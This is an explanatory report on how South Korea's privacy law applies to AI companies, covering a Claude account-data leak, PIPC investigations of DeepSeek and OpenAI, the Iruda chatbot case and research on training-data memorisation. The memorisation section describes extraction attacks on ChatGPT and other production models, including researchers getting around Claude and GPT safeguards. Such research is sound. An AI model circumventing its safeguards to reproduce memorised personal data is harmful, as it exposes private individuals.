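Japan has also set new rules for companies that process data on others' behalf, in an amended privacy act promulgated on 17 July 2026. Most of the act will take effect within two years of that date. *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (渡邉, 2026) devotes a chapter to these rules.

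### What a small customer can check

Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on business customers' data by default, so a shop that buys API access on these terms largely avoids the problem that Cho describes. The danger is greater if an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a free personal account, where training is on unless the user has turned it off. Article 28 of PIPA requires the shop to supervise staff who handle personal information, so the provider's business terms would not protect the shop in that case.

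Standard terms also give a shoe shop protections it could not have negotiated, but the shop cannot change the terms. Providers publish a data processing agreement, the contract that sets out how they handle customers' data. 황 finds that some of these agreements reflect Korean security requirements in detail while others do not. A business should compare them before choosing a provider and record the reasons for its choice.

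Supervision after that is much harder. A Korean company can visit a local contractor, have it fill in a checklist and collect its staff training materials. 황 considers this unrealistic with the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A provider could reply that it cannot show thousands of customers around its premises, that every visit would create a security risk, and that a professional auditor's report is better evidence than a customer's own inspection. The point about evidence is convincing, but the reply does not meet the standard of the Seoul High Court, which expected the company to look for itself. Korean businesses can therefore hardly fulfil their duty, and 황 expects future PIPC guidance and court decisions to show what will satisfy it.

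The PIPC has had trouble with its own contractors. ET News (2026) reported in *보안인증 없는 구글폼…개보위 사업에 쓰였다* that an industry association the PIPC hired to run a course on writing privacy policies took sign-ups through Google Forms, which lacked security certification. The PIPC was late with the guidance it had promised on how the entrustment rules apply to outside survey tools.

A small customer can at least use the controls it has. In 2021 the PIPC penalised a Korean online service for a fault in its own settings. The service kept personal information on Amazon's cloud without limiting access to approved IP addresses, so someone who had obtained access rights to the database could get in from anywhere on the internet. 황 recommends regular checks of access rights, account management, training settings and changes to the provider's policies, with a written record of each check. These steps make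 a leak on the customer's side less likely and help show that the customer took care, but they would not reveal a weakness in the provider's servers.

If the AI company was at fault and the shop has already compensated its customers, the shop can claim back the AI company's share. For example, if 1,000 customers receive 100,000 won each, the shop pays 100 million won. If a court found the AI company 80 per cent at fault, the shop could recover 80 million. But if the contract limited the AI company's liability to one year's fees, and the shop paid 5 million won a year, it might recover only 5 million. For a small business, the liability clause may therefore matter more than any other in the contract.

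### The AI company's own customer list

The AI company also keeps information about the shop itself, such as the name and email address of the person who manages the account. It uses it to send bills, offer support and sell upgrades. These are the company's own purposes, so it is the controller of this information.

The leak of Claude business accounts seems to have been mainly of this kind. If so, Anthropic had to protect the list, report the leak, and notify the people on the list. An employee whose details leaked could claim damages from Anthropic under Article 39, and Anthropic would have to prove it was not at fault. Her employer never entrusted the list to Anthropic, so the employer would not be responsible for Anthropic's security, and the two companies need no Article 26 contract for the list.

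The usage figures in the leaked records are harder to classify. Anthropic needs them for billing, but a customer may also want them for tracking how its staff use Claude. If Anthropic held some records on a customer's behalf, the customer was the controller for those records and had its own duty to notify its employees and report the leak. Its 72 hours would have begun no later than 7 November, when it received Anthropic's email, and ended by 10 November, the day the PIPC opened its investigation. A customer that waited for the results of Anthropic's further inquiries could have missed this deadline. Anthropic's own report of the leak is only weak evidence that it saw itself as the controller, because entrustees have to report leaks too.

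Resellers such as Samsung SDS add another company to the chain. When an employee of a Samsung affiliate types a customer's details into Claude, the affiliate is probably the controller, Samsung SDS its entrustee, and Anthropic a subcontractor. Samsung SDS would need the affiliate's consent to use Anthropic, and a warning from Anthropic about a leak might have to pass through both companies before reaching the people affected.

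### The software supplier

Anthropic was a customer of the company whose software let Cathedral in. Like the shoe shop, it depended on a product it had not written and could not fully inspect.

The supplier's legal position depends on whether it handled the records. If it stored or processed them for Anthropic, it was an entrustee, so Anthropic had to supervise it and the supplier had its own duties on security and leaks. If Anthropic ran the software on its own systems and the supplier never touched the data, the supplier had only sold a faulty product. Anthropic might have a claim against it under their contract, but PIPA's rules on entrustees would not apply. Neither the supplier's identity nor how Anthropic used its software is public.

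Anthropic remains answerable to the people on the list in both situations. On 11 February 2026 the PIPC penalised the Korean arms of Louis Vuitton, Dior and Tiffany after leaks from customer management software they used as an online service. The leaks affected about 3.6 million Louis Vuitton customers and 1.95 million Dior customers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission imposed administrative fines against Louis Vuitton*. Digital Today reported that the PIPC stressed that buying such a service does not remove a company's responsibility for personal information or transfer it to someone else. Companies must make full use of the service's protective functions.

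According to The Asia Business Daily's *Louis Vuitton, Dior, and Tiffany Fined Around 36 Billion Won*, Dior had not restricted access by IP address or blocked tools for downloading data in bulk. It also did not review its access logs at least once a month, and it did not notice the leak for more than three months.

Anthropic can point to differences between its case and Dior's. Cathedral exploited a weakness in the product that a customer cannot fix, whereas Dior had not used the protections available to it. Anthropic cut off the intruder within about two days. The PIPC also found no fault with OpenAI's security after the ChatGPT bug of 2023.

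An unknown flaw may explain how Cathedral got in, but the customer usually decides what a piece of software can access. If Anthropic had given a sales tool far more access than it needed, its position would be closer to Dior's than to OpenAI's. European law has a similar test. In the 2023 case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a controller is not excused from paying compensation merely because hackers caused the damage. To avoid paying, it must prove that it was in no way responsible.

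A supplier of this kind can also affect the shoe shop's customers. If the AI company stores support chats with another firm, that firm becomes a subcontractor for the shop's data. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the AI company is fully liable to the shop for the subcontractor's failures. PIPA counts subcontractors as entrustees, so even if the shop has never dealt with the firm, it has to publish the firm's name and supervise it, and may have to compensate the woman with the injured foot if the firm breaks the law.

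## How a regulator investigates a foreign AI company

If someone steals the shoe shop's customer chats, PIPC officials can visit the shop in Busan and read its records. They have no authority to search premises in another country, so they have to send written demands to the AI company in the United States. The company's answers depend partly on how much it wants to keep doing business in South Korea.

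### The steps of a PIPC investigation

Some PIPC investigations start with press reports rather than a leak report. The PIPC began investigating KT, one of South Korea's three mobile carriers, after the press covered a series of fraudulent mobile payments on 10 September 2025. Press reports also led it to question Google. Information about people's requests to remove digital sex crime material had appeared on outside websites, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea investigates Google over exposure of digital sex crime data*. On 7 September 2026, the PIPC asked Google for details, including what kinds of information had been exposed and how long Google had provided it.

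PIPC staff first review the information they have and decide whether to open a formal investigation. In Anthropic's case this took ten days. A minor case can end at this stage.

A formal investigation starts with a written notice. Until October 2023, officials could announce an urgent on-site inspection orally, but they now have to give written notice even in urgent cases, according to Hwawoo. The same revision of the PIPC's rules set out how a company can ask for a later inspection or for more time to submit documents and comments. This is useful to a foreign company that has to gather records from engineers in another time zone.

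The PIPC then demands documents, which Article 63 of PIPA (English text in Prighter's *Requests for Materials and Inspections*) allows when it suspects a violation or has received a report or complaint about one. If the company does not hand over the documents, or appears to have broken the law, officials may enter its offices and those of others connected with the violation. They may not publish what they collect, which may include security logs, or pass it to third parties, except where PIPA provides for it.

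When the investigators have finished, the PIPC tells the company in writing what sanction it intends to impose, and the company can reply. The commissioners then vote. Under the 2023 text of PIPA, at least five of the nine must attend and a majority of those present must agree, so three votes can decide a case. A commissioner who is related to a party, or has advised or represented one in the matter, may not take part. Panels of three, called sub-commissions, can decide minor or repetitive cases, but only unanimously.

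The company can object in writing to an administrative fine, and a court then rules on it. It can challenge a surcharge or a corrective order by filing an administrative appeal or a lawsuit. Chambers counts three lawsuits against the PIPC in 2024, worth 61.1 billion won, and seven in 2025 up to November, worth 167.4 billion won.

Article 63-2, added in 2023, also allows the PIPC to carry out a preliminary inspection of a company that nobody has accused of wrongdoing, if the risk of an incident is high (Prighter's *Preliminary Fact-Finding Inspections*). If the PIPC finds a violation, it recommends a correction, and the company has ten days to say whether it accepts. Acceptance has the same legal effect as a corrective order. If the company refuses, or accepts but doesn't act, officials can carry out an ordinary inspection. Shin & Kim describe a plan for the PIPC to use preliminary inspections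 more from June 2026, sorting sectors by risk and announcing in advance which of the riskiest it will check.

### Why PIPA applies to companies abroad

The GDPR expressly covers companies outside the European Union that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, but PIPA has no such clause. South Korea's Network Act and its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, both apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users, so a company could argue that legislators deliberately left such a clause out of PIPA.

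An April 2024 guideline from the PIPC explains when Korean privacy law applies to a foreign company. According to Chambers, the PIPC considers whether the company offers goods or services to people in South Korea, whether its activities affect them, and whether it has an establishment there. OpenAI had no Korean office in 2023, but it met the first test because it had paying ChatGPT subscribers in South Korea. DeepSeek could have argued that it was not targeting Korean users, since its privacy policy was not available in Korean at launch. But its app was in the Korean app stores, and its handling of Korean users' prompts affected them.

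The guideline does not bind a court. Article 31-2 of PIPA is a better argument, because it requires some companies "with no address or place of business" in South Korea to name a representative there. That duty would make little sense if the law did not apply to them.

The PIPC has also acted against foreign companies over data about people who are not their customers. In November 2025 it issued corrective orders to Starbucks Corporation and its Hong Kong contractor over data they had gathered on Korean suppliers' employees for Starbucks' ethical sourcing programme (MLex's *Starbucks, NamuWiki face privacy action in South Korea for data lapses, non-compliance* (2025)).

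The PIPC had less success that month with the operator of an online wiki, probably NamuWiki, which MLex named in the same report. The operator repeatedly refused to hand over documents, arguing that Korean law did not apply to it because its headquarters were abroad. The PIPC referred the operator to law enforcement, which is a serious step but does not get the PIPC the documents.

### The domestic agent

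The representative required by Article 31-2 is called a domestic agent. The agent must have an address in South Korea, and the company must appoint it in writing and name it in the privacy policy. Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents* lists three tasks for the agent: doing the work of a privacy officer, including handling complaints; reporting leaks and notifying the people affected; and submitting the documents that the PIPC demands. If the agent breaks the law in doing this work, PIPA treats the violation as the company's own.

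A company with no Korean address needs an agent if it meets any of these conditions, according to Prighter's *Scope of Those to Be Designated as Domestic Agents*:

- Its total sales in the previous year were at least one trillion won.
- It held personal information on an average of at least one million people in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year.
- The PIPC has demanded documents from it and has resolved that it needs an agent.

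The user count is based on the previous year, so an AI app that gains two million Korean users in January may not pass the threshold until the following year. Until then, the PIPC can use the third condition if it wants a local contact.

South Korea has required foreign online services to name a domestic representative since 2020, and other foreign companies since 2023, according to Law.asia's *Doing business in Korea*. Many companies complied by hiring a law firm. In September 2025 the PIPC found that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had named a law firm or another separate entity despite having Korean subsidiaries, and it told all 16 to name their subsidiaries instead (Asia Business Daily's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives*).

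Since 2 October 2025, a foreign company that has set up a Korean subsidiary, or controls a Korean company, must appoint that subsidiary or company as its agent and supervise the agent's work. Control means holding at least 30 per cent of the equity or having power over board appointments, according to MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy decree tightens oversight of foreign service providers* (2025). Companies had six months to comply, until early April 2026.

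A subsidiary has staff, a bank account and a reputation in South Korea, and it can get answers from headquarters more easily than an outside lawyer can. But its staff may know very little about the systems the PIPC is asking about. A sales office in Seoul is unlikely to have access to server logs in the United States, and the law does not require the company to keep a copy in South Korea.

### DeepSeek in 2025

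The PIPC's case against DeepSeek began with general questions about how the newly popular chatbot handled personal information, and did not concern the database that Wiz had found open. The PIPC sent the questions to DeepSeek's headquarters in China on 31 January 2025 and also began testing the service. It found problems with the privacy policy and with how the app communicated with outside companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

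DeepSeek named a domestic agent on 10 February. It admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law when it launched worldwide, and it followed a PIPC recommendation to withdraw the app. New downloads in South Korea stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February, but people who already had the app could keep using it, so the suspension did not protect them.

The PIPC ran the case as a preliminary inspection under Article 63-2. It announced the results on 24 April, 83 days after its first questions. South Korea was the first country to publish the findings of an investigation into DeepSeek, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*.

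The PIPC's main finding was that DeepSeek had sent users' personal information to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. Nam Seok, who headed the PIPC's investigations, pointed out that ChatGPT and other chatbots also send data abroad. The PIPC objected to the lack of notice and consent, not to the transfer itself.

One of the four was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had sent it the text of users' prompts and details of their devices, networks and apps. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had done so to improve the user experience and had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*). It also accepted that sending them had been unnecessary, according to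 GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek's Privacy Practices* (2025).

The PIPC found other faults, several of which DeepSeek corrected before the announcement. DeepSeek had trained its models on prompts without letting users opt out, and added an opt-out on 17 March. It claimed not to collect information from children under 14 but did not check users' ages until the inspection was under way. Its privacy policy did not explain how it deleted data or kept it secure, as Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports.

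The PIPC divided its demands into corrections and improvements. The corrections carried more weight because they would bind DeepSeek like an order once it accepted them. DeepSeek had to establish a proper legal basis for its data transfers abroad, have Volcano immediately destroy the prompts it held, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. The improvements covered security, children's data, safeguards for training data and the domestic agent. The agent was still on the list in April, so appointing one in February had apparently not settled the matter. DeepSeek had ten days to accept the corrections and then 60 days to report on its progress.

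The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April, after 72 days, with a Korean privacy policy. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes this as a partial acceptance of the recommendations. At the April briefing, Nam had said that DeepSeek could decide for itself when to resume downloads once it had accepted and carried out the corrections, according to Asia Business Daily.

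The app's removal from stores was the PIPC's strongest means of pressure, and the PIPC could have waited for proof that Volcano had destroyed the prompts before the app returned. But DeepSeek had agreed to the suspension, and keeping the app out against the company's will would have required a formal order to suspend processing, which DeepSeek could have challenged in court. The voluntary approach produced changes in under three months, while the PIPC needed more than nine months to sanction KT, though that case was larger and more technical.

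### The recommendations of September 2026

DeepSeek came up again on 9 September 2026, when the commissioners voted to recommend improvements to five companies whose privacy policies had scored poorly in the PIPC's 2025 evaluation. NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026) reports what the PIPC found when it checked how the companies handled privacy requests.

| Company | What happened to requests |
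|---|---|
| Wrtn, a Korean AI company | It did not answer |
| DeepSeek | It answered Korean users in Chinese |
| Tesla Korea | It answered Korean users in English |
| OpenAI | Its domestic agent told callers to write to an email address, and nobody answered the emails |
| Nike | The same as OpenAI |

The PIPC asked OpenAI and Nike to supervise their domestic agents more closely. It had already criticised OpenAI in 2023 for not making clear who represented it in South Korea, so OpenAI had less excuse than a newcomer. By the time of the check, some other foreign companies had improved by translating their instructions from English into Korean or reorganising how their agents handled complaints.

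An unanswered email is less serious than a leak, but a person who fears that her chats have leaked would use the same channel to ask what data a company holds about her. If nobody replies, she can complain to the PIPC, but that is a lot of trouble to get information the company should have given her.

An improvement recommendation carries no penalty, but the company must make a sincere effort to follow it and tell the PIPC what it has done. Overall compliance with the PIPC's orders and recommendations looks good. Of the 108 with deadlines in the first half of 2025, companies and public bodies had carried out 103 or submitted plans to do so, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). However, that figure counts plans together with completed changes, and plans are easier to produce.

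### The plans of October 2026

The PIPC received 167 leak reports in 2022, 447 in 2025, and 432 in the first half of 2026. On 3 October it published a plan for handling them faster. According to ZDNet Korea, the PIPC aims to finish important cases within 12 months, ordinary ones within six and minor ones within three. A case is important if it affects at least a million people, involves the hacking of a major public system, or causes great public concern. The PIPC will set up dedicated teams for these cases and send staff to the site straight after an incident to identify the affected systems and preserve evidence.

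Anthropic's leak seems too small to meet the first condition, but it might meet the last. The PIPC has not announced how it classifies the case.

The PIPC wants its three-member sub-commissions, which now deal mostly with administrative fines, to decide cases with expected surcharges of up to 100 million won, and later up to one billion. Of 200 past surcharges, 107 were below the lower limit and 169 below the higher one. Sub-commissions could therefore eventually decide about 85 per cent of surcharge cases, which would leave the full commission more time for the largest ones.

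Under the plan, the PIPC also intends to tell companies when it closes a minor case without investigating and when an investigation is prolonged. In large cases, it would explain its factual findings before deciding on a sanction.

Ten days later the PIPC's chair, Song Kyung-hee, told the National Assembly that she also wanted stronger penalties for obstruction. 안 and 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 개보위원장 "개인신용정보 유출에 무거운 책임감⋯금융·공공기관 중점 조사"*, report that she proposed a levy on companies that do not cooperate with an investigation and a new surcharge for hiding or destroying evidence. Under Korean law, a levy of this kind can usually be charged repeatedly until the company complies.

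Only some of the measures in her speech were already law, and ZDNet Korea's fuller account helps to show which. The table also uses the 2023 text of PIPA for the existing penalties.

| Subject | Already law | Planned in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to hand over documents | Administrative fine of up to 30 million won. If the aim is to hide or play down a violation, up to two years in prison or a criminal fine of up to 20 million won | A levy to force compliance |
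| Hiding or destroying evidence | The same criminal penalties, if it happens during an inspection | A surcharge |
| Surcharge of up to 10 per cent of revenue for the gravest cases | In force since 11 September 2026 | – |
| Dedicated teams and time targets | The PIPC can organise its own work | In stages |
| Wider role for sub-commissions | Minor and repetitive cases | Small surcharges, then larger ones |

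The PIPC cannot impose the levy or the new surcharge unless the National Assembly passes a law creating them. That law would probably apply only to later conduct, so Anthropic and other companies now under investigation would face the existing rules.

The background to the proposals is the investigation of the mobile carriers. When the PIPC sanctioned KT in June 2026, it also decided to accuse the company of obstructing its work. It referred a second carrier, LG Uplus, to investigators for tampering with evidence, including taking affected servers out of service before the investigation began. Article 73 already makes it an offence to destroy material when officials come to inspect, but it may not cover a company that scraps a server earlier. A surcharge could close this gap, depending on how lawmakers word it.

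The levy would help most against a company that delays. At present, a large AI company could pay 30 million won and keep its documents, unless prosecutors could prove it meant to hide a violation. A levy that grows with time would make withholding them more expensive. It would do little against a company like the wiki operator, which may have no property in South Korea that the PIPC could seize.

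If a company refuses to provide its revenue figures, the PIPC can already estimate them from financial statements, prices and the size of similar companies, and it bases the surcharge on total revenue. A company may therefore pay a larger surcharge if it withholds its accounts.

### The European Union

In the EU, the regulator of the country where a company has its main European office usually leads the investigation and drafts the decision. Regulators in other affected countries have four weeks to object. If the regulators can't agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding vote. The company deals mainly with one regulator, but the process can take years.

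This system did not apply to ChatGPT at first, because OpenAI had no office in the EU. Each national regulator could act alone, and Italy's did. In April 2023 the Board set up a task force so that regulators could share information and avoid contradicting one another. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users, and Ireland's regulator now leads on what OpenAI has done since then. The task force's report of May 2024 gave preliminary views and a common set of questions for OpenAI, but the task force could not impose penalties. In February 2025 the Board extended the task force's work to AI enforcement in general.

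A company with no EU office has to deal with each EU regulator separately. In June 2025, for example, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. The two companies had to review the report and decide whether to block the app in Germany. South Korea's regulator, by contrast, had got DeepSeek to agree to withdraw the app. Berlin's approach avoids having to enforce an order in China, but it leaves the decision to two American companies.

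### The United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its power over unfair and deceptive business practices and often asks whether a company kept its own promises. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, but it has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand if the company refuses. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI, which included questions about the ChatGPT bug of March 2023. The FTC normally investigates in private, and it appears to have announced no outcome.

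The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. It did this in September 2025 with seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to find out how their chatbots affect children. Such a study is broadly similar to a Korean preliminary inspection, but it doesn't end with corrections for each company.

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer and privacy laws and can act without the FTC. When Texas opened an investigation of DeepSeek in February 2025, it also demanded from Apple and Google what they knew about the app, including the documents DeepSeek had given them before its launch. Texas can reach American companies more easily than it can reach DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

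Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint that it had collected and disclosed personal information without consent. The regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May. The federal commissioner can compel evidence but has to ask a court for a binding order, while the three provincial regulators can issue orders themselves. Together, the four can combine their powers and avoid sending OpenAI four sets of questions. They were still investigating in mid-2025.

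| | Who investigates | Means of getting evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The PIPC, with KISA's help | Document demands; inspections in South Korea | The commissioners |
| European Union | The regulator where the company has its main EU office, or each national regulator if it has none | Document demands; inspections in the regulator's own country | The lead regulator, or the European Data Protection Board in a dispute |
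| United States | The FTC and state attorneys general | Demands that courts can enforce | The FTC or a court, or a settlement |
| Canada | Federal and provincial commissioners, sometimes jointly | Compelled evidence | Provincial regulators; a court for binding federal orders |

### What investigators can check from Seoul

Investigators do not need a company's cooperation to test what a user can see. They can install an app, record which outside servers it contacts, read the privacy policy, and call the domestic agent. The PIPC tested DeepSeek's app this way in February 2025, and its checks in 2026 found that emails to OpenAI had gone unanswered.

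Such tests cannot show what a company does with data once it reaches the company's servers. After 10 April 2025, a tester in Seoul could have confirmed that the DeepSeek app no longer sent prompts straight to Volcano, but not whether DeepSeek's own servers were forwarding copies.

Confirming that data has been deleted is even harder. The PIPC told DeepSeek to have the prompts at Volcano destroyed, but it could not search Volcano's computers in Beijing, and a backup might survive even if both companies were honest.

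Logs are better evidence than statements, but the company chooses what to export. An investigator can ask for the raw files, look for missing hours, and question the engineers by video. A cooperative company will usually answer, because gaps in its logs look bad. An uncooperative one can claim it kept the logs for only 30 days, and the PIPC may be unable to disprove this. The plan to send staff to the site immediately will help least here, since the affected servers are abroad.

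Records held by others can fill some of the gaps. In Anthropic's case, Cathedral knows what its agents opened, and the software supplier may have its own logs. If their records matched Anthropic's, Anthropic's statement that nobody reached customers' conversations would be much stronger. But Cathedral is also an American company, and the supplier may be too, so the PIPC may have to rely on their goodwill as well.

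The PIPC could also ask a foreign regulator for help. Under a 2006 law, the FTC can use its own powers to gather evidence for a foreign agency in some consumer protection cases, and it can demand documents directly from companies in San Francisco. There is no public sign that the PIPC has requested such help in an AI case. Chambers reports that the PIPC wants to build an international network for regulators to share information.

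Lying to the PIPC to hide a violation is a crime in South Korea, and both the employee and the company can be prosecuted. An engineer in California is unlikely to be jailed in Korea, so the threat works mainly on companies with business to lose in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell to large Korean businesses, whose security staff will read the PIPC's findings.

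## When conversations and personal information are used for training

In January 2021 the PIPC began investigating Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup that had trained a chatbot on private messages people had uploaded for a different purpose. The company had not been hacked, but a regulator can act over such training even if every record stays on the company's own servers. A trained model can also leak data later by repeating its training text.

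### Iruda

Scatter Lab gave its chatbot, Iruda, the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot ran on Facebook Messenger and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, the press covered the story, and the PIPC opened its investigation on 12 January.

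The messages came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. People uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, to find out, for example, how much a partner cared about them. Between February 2020 and January 2021, Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 users, to develop and run Iruda. The company made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them.

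Scatter Lab put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, and Iruda chose its replies from them. Someone chatting with Iruda could therefore receive a message that a woman had once sent to her boyfriend.

Scatter Lab relied on a clause about "new service development" in the terms that users accepted when they logged in to the two apps. The PIPC decided that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have expected from those words that their messages would go into a chatbot. Scatter Lab had therefore used the information beyond the purpose for which it collected it. Even if Scatter Lab had not yet thought of the chatbot when users accepted the terms, it could have asked them again once it was building Iruda and knew what it wanted the messages for. But it would still not have been asking the other person in each conversation, who may never have heard of Scatter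 Lab.

The company had also posted AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021, and the files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and revealed people's gender and relationships. The PIPC treated this as a breach of the rules on pseudonymised information, meaning information altered so that it no longer identifies anyone without extra details. A company that shares such information must leave out anything that could identify a person.

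The Korean press often called the whole affair a leak, and the GitHub files come closest to being one because strangers could download them. Under the current definition, Scatter Lab could argue that the files were not leaked because it published them voluntarily, though this argument would be weaker if it had not noticed that they contained names.

On 28 April 2021, the PIPC found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (then about 93,000 US dollars), or about 170 won for each of the 600,000 users. The total consisted of a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million. The violations included collecting the information of more than 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent. Yoon Jong-in, then the PIPC's chair, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

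About 300 people were joining a lawsuit against Scatter Lab in January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025 and awarded up to 400,000 won per person, as Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was scientific research, for which Korean law does not require consent. Scatter Lab appealed, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, and no outcome appears to be public.

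At the maximum award, 300 people would receive a total of 120 million won, more than the PIPC's entire penalty. The same award to all 600,000 users would total 240 billion won, but the judgment covers only the people who sued. Such claims usually expire three years after the victim learns of the harm, so most of the other users are probably too late to sue.

### How researchers measure memorisation

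Iruda could send real messages because Scatter Lab had stored them in a database. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually generate their answers piece by piece, but can also reproduce text they were trained on.

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it can become so good at predicting a particular passage, especially one that occurs many times in the data, that it can write the passage out. This is called memorisation, and getting the model to output the passage is called extraction. Models do not memorise all of their training data, but if a long and unusual passage comes out word for word, the model must have stored it, as two scholars quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books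 from open-weight language models* (2025) argue.

A common test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. A more precise version calculates the probability that it will, which is the product of the probabilities of each token in the rest of the passage. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a 99 per cent chance, it will reproduce the passage in about 60 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per token, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 30 per cent, the chance is less than one in a trillion trillion, so a long exact match is unlikely to be due to luck.

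Researchers can still mistake other things for memorisation. A model may guess a standard legal notice because such notices are alike, or it may copy a passage that the researcher put in the question. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. Capable models repeated a given passage about equally well whether or not it came from their training data, so asking them to repeat it did not measure memorisation.

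Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that a language model can reproduce personal information from its training data. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised. By checking these against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data, they confirmed that 604 were memorised. Of these, 46 contained people's names in text that did not come from news reports, and 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. Some of the memorised passages had appeared in only one training document.

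In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about 200 dollars on queries to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to behave as an assistant, and extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. They confirmed the passages by searching about nine terabytes of text from the web. About 17 per cent of the outputs they examined contained memorised details that could identify someone, such as an email address or phone number. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites other studies which found that larger models memorise more and that repetition in the training data increases memorisation.

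The most thorough recent tests use books. In the 2025 study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, was 0.13 per cent.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then measured how much of a book four commercial models reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches, although the models have safeguards against this. For the first Harry Potter novel, the result was 95.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for Grok 3 and 4 per cent for GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, but not those of the other two. They used different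 settings for each model, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the companies, and all four companies have since released newer models.

A private message may appear in the training data once, unlike a famous novel with many copies online. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Models can also memorise only a limited amount, which Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text can run to tens of terabytes.

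The typical private person therefore faces a small risk from any one model. But the 2021 test did find phone numbers and addresses, and a company cannot easily know in advance whose details its model has kept.

Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and identifying details before training. They can also use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one piece of text can influence the model. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way, and found no detectable memorisation when it tested the model with 50-token passages. However, Google said models trained this way were roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

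If a model trained on users' chats gives a stranger a real user's name and diagnosis, this seems to fit the Korean definition of a leak, since the company did not choose to release the information. The case for calling it a leak is weaker if the model repeats a phone number from a public web page. Either way, the company may never find out, because its logs record the model's answer but not where the answer came from.

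### Whether a model contains personal data

If a trained model contains personal data, anyone who stores or shares the model needs a lawful basis, and people can ask for their data to be deleted from it. Stealing the model's files might also count as a data leak, even before the thief extracts any text from them.

Hamburg's privacy regulator argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that a language model does not contain personal data. A model has no entry for a person called Mia Müller, only tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and numerical relationships that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü". In the regulator's view, these describe language and not a person. EU judges have treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to someone, which the regulator argues a fragment of a name does not do.

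The Hamburg regulator also argued that extraction attacks take time and expertise, that an output may match the training data by coincidence, and that checking the result requires training data that outsiders rarely have. Breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be illegal. Under EU case law, a way of identifying someone counts in deciding whether data is personal only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort.

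It concluded that people can demand deletion or correction of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model itself. It also concluded that a company can lawfully use a model that another developer trained unlawfully, although the training itself must comply with the GDPR.

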